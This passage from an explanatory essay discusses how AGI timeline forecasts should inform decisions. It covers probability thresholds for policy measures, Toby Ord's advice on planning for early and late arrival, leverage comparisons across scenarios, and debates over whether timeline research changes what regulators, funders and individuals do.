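Published medians are a poor guide to whether people's probability for 2030 is above the 5% threshold. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast for machines that can do every task has a median of 2047 but reaches 10% by 2027, so it clearly justifies the measure. The combined forecast for machines that can do every occupation doesn't reach 10% until 2037, and its probability for 2030 could be above or below 5%. For this decision, the organisers would help most by publishing the probability for 2030 under both wordings of the question.

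In general, the threshold is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If the measure cost 6 instead of 1, the threshold would be 30%, and the forecasters with medians of 2029 and 2040 would disagree about whether to adopt it. If it still cost 1 but prevented only 2% of the loss, the threshold would be 50%. People who seem to disagree about timelines may therefore disagree instead about whether a policy works.

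The loss of 100 also depends on a judgement about how dangerous AGI is, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that estimate. If someone counts extinction as an infinite loss, the threshold falls to zero and any measure with the slightest chance of helping is justified, whatever its drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A decision-maker should at least check whether the answer changes when the loss is 10 or 1,000.

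One doctoral researcher in AI risk assessment recommends finding the thresholds first, then estimating a rough range of plausible probabilities. If the range doesn't cross a threshold, the analysis can stop. If it does, the next step is to ask whether a better estimate would be worth the effort.

### Planning for early and late arrival

A single threshold is enough to decide on one measure, but most organisations have to choose among many projects that would produce results at different times. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks a wide distribution is right when well-informed people keep disagreeing, because anyone who adopts a narrow one must assume that nearly all the others are wrong.

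Ord warns policymakers against using this uncertainty to justify picking a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't, even though experts consider that more likely. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is also a mistake, because it will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be possible.

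He advises governments to hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field. By 2035, other companies might lead the industry, China might make its own advanced chips, and voters might demand regulation that is politically impossible today. Plans that depend on the current government or leading company would then be of little use.

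Ord's example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Suppose the book would be worth 100 if it comes out in time, and a quicker project would be worth 60. The book's expected value is then 80, which is still higher than the quicker project's. But Ord also points out that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, which makes immediate work more valuable. If this raises the quicker project's value by half, to 90, the quicker project is the better choice.

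### Where effort has most effect

The commenter on *Broad Timelines* who wanted most people to focus on short timelines argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that a world that still resembles today's is easier to plan for. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AGI comes late. He estimated a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. With that figure, Ord's book would keep only half its value and be worth less than the quicker project, even without the adjustment for neglect. Some of this difference comes from the milestone, since AI research would probably be automated before AI transforms the world.

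The commenter is right that people should compare scenarios by multiplying the probability of each by how much good they could do in it, which the literature calls leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts this principle but disputes the commenter's conclusion. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later arrival gives people more time to train researchers and build institutions. The date also affects how good the future is likely to be if humanity keeps control. Forethought estimates that such a future would be 30–50% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. It would be less valuable with arrival in 2045 than in 2035, because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence.

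Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 1.8 percentage points if AI research is automated by 2027 and by 1 point if that happens around 2035. If the later future is 40% more valuable, her leverage is still higher in the early scenario, by 1.8 to 1.4. But if she gives the early scenario a 20% chance and the later one 40%, the later one deserves more of her effort:

20% × 1.8 = 0.36, and 40% × 1.4 = 0.56.

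In a rough research note, Forethought concludes that people who can work on the problem immediately probably have most leverage in the earlier scenarios, and funders in somewhat later ones, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. It also concludes that efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. These estimates of leverage are even harder to check than the probabilities, so a calculation like the researcher's is most useful for seeing which assumption decides the result.

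### Whether timeline research changes decisions

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that further work on timelines would be less useful than it first appears. He thought the early research had made sense but had by then delivered much of its value. Surveys had already shown that experts considered AGI this century plausible, and another survey was unlikely to persuade people who remained unconvinced. Most useful actions, such as assessing the risks of current systems and getting competent people into government, made sense on any reasonable timeline. He and his colleagues had confidently expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but this forecast hadn't helped them prepare very much, and they still had to study each system when it appeared.

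Commenters replied with examples of decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Doubling the estimated probability of AGI within ten years can justify spending twice as much on a measure that only matters if AGI comes by then. A technology that needs 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value to someone whose median estimate for AGI is 20 years away. One safety researcher said he would improve existing methods if he had five years, look for new concepts if he had ten, and train other people if he had 20, but that the difference between 20 and 25 years hardly mattered. Brundage granted that decisions about funding an AI company could depend more on dates than the policies he had considered.

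He has since disowned the argument. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he says he now thinks most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, and that someone has to explain credibly why it is. He had previously thought better forecasts would persuade few of the people who were still unconvinced. A forecast can persuade a minister to act this year even if the best policy would be the same for any date before 2040. The power to persuade also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, so this use of forecasts works only if readers can check the evidence.

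A later sceptical post, *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to*, argues that forecasts often make people's decisions worse. Some people abandon a promising project because it would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median as a deadline, forgetting that a project can do good before it peaks and that AGI has an even chance of arriving after the median. These mistakes are a good reason to teach people to read a distribution, and an even better reason to give them more than a median.

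### What a regulator, a funder and an individual need

A regulator needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before a rule could take effect, and needs reasons it can explain to the people the rule would burden. It also needs to know what the forecast assumes about regulation. If forecasters expect governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, they will put the risk of an impact close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecast of late AGI may assume that a rule will be adopted, in which case the forecast is not a reason to reject that rule.

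Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether such policies should also work if the risk is high. They should, and a measure that is easy to justify may do too little in that case. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by starting with reversible measures and announcing in advance which developments would lead to stricter ones. Forecasts of those developments would then be more useful than another median estimate of when AGI will arrive.

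A research funder can divide money among several scenarios, so it needs the whole probability distribution and can act on a 10% chance that most individuals would have to ignore. Conditional forecasts are especially useful to it. For example, if AI systems will soon be able to do much of the research themselves, the funder may want to save money to pay for their work, but if that stage is likely to last only a few weeks, there won't be time to spend the savings well.

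A person choosing a career usually has one main job at a time and needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before a particular plan produces results. A student considering a five-year doctorate can compare that probability with the value of the best alternative, as in Ord's example of the book. The right choice also depends on the person. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people at leading AI developers and in important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.
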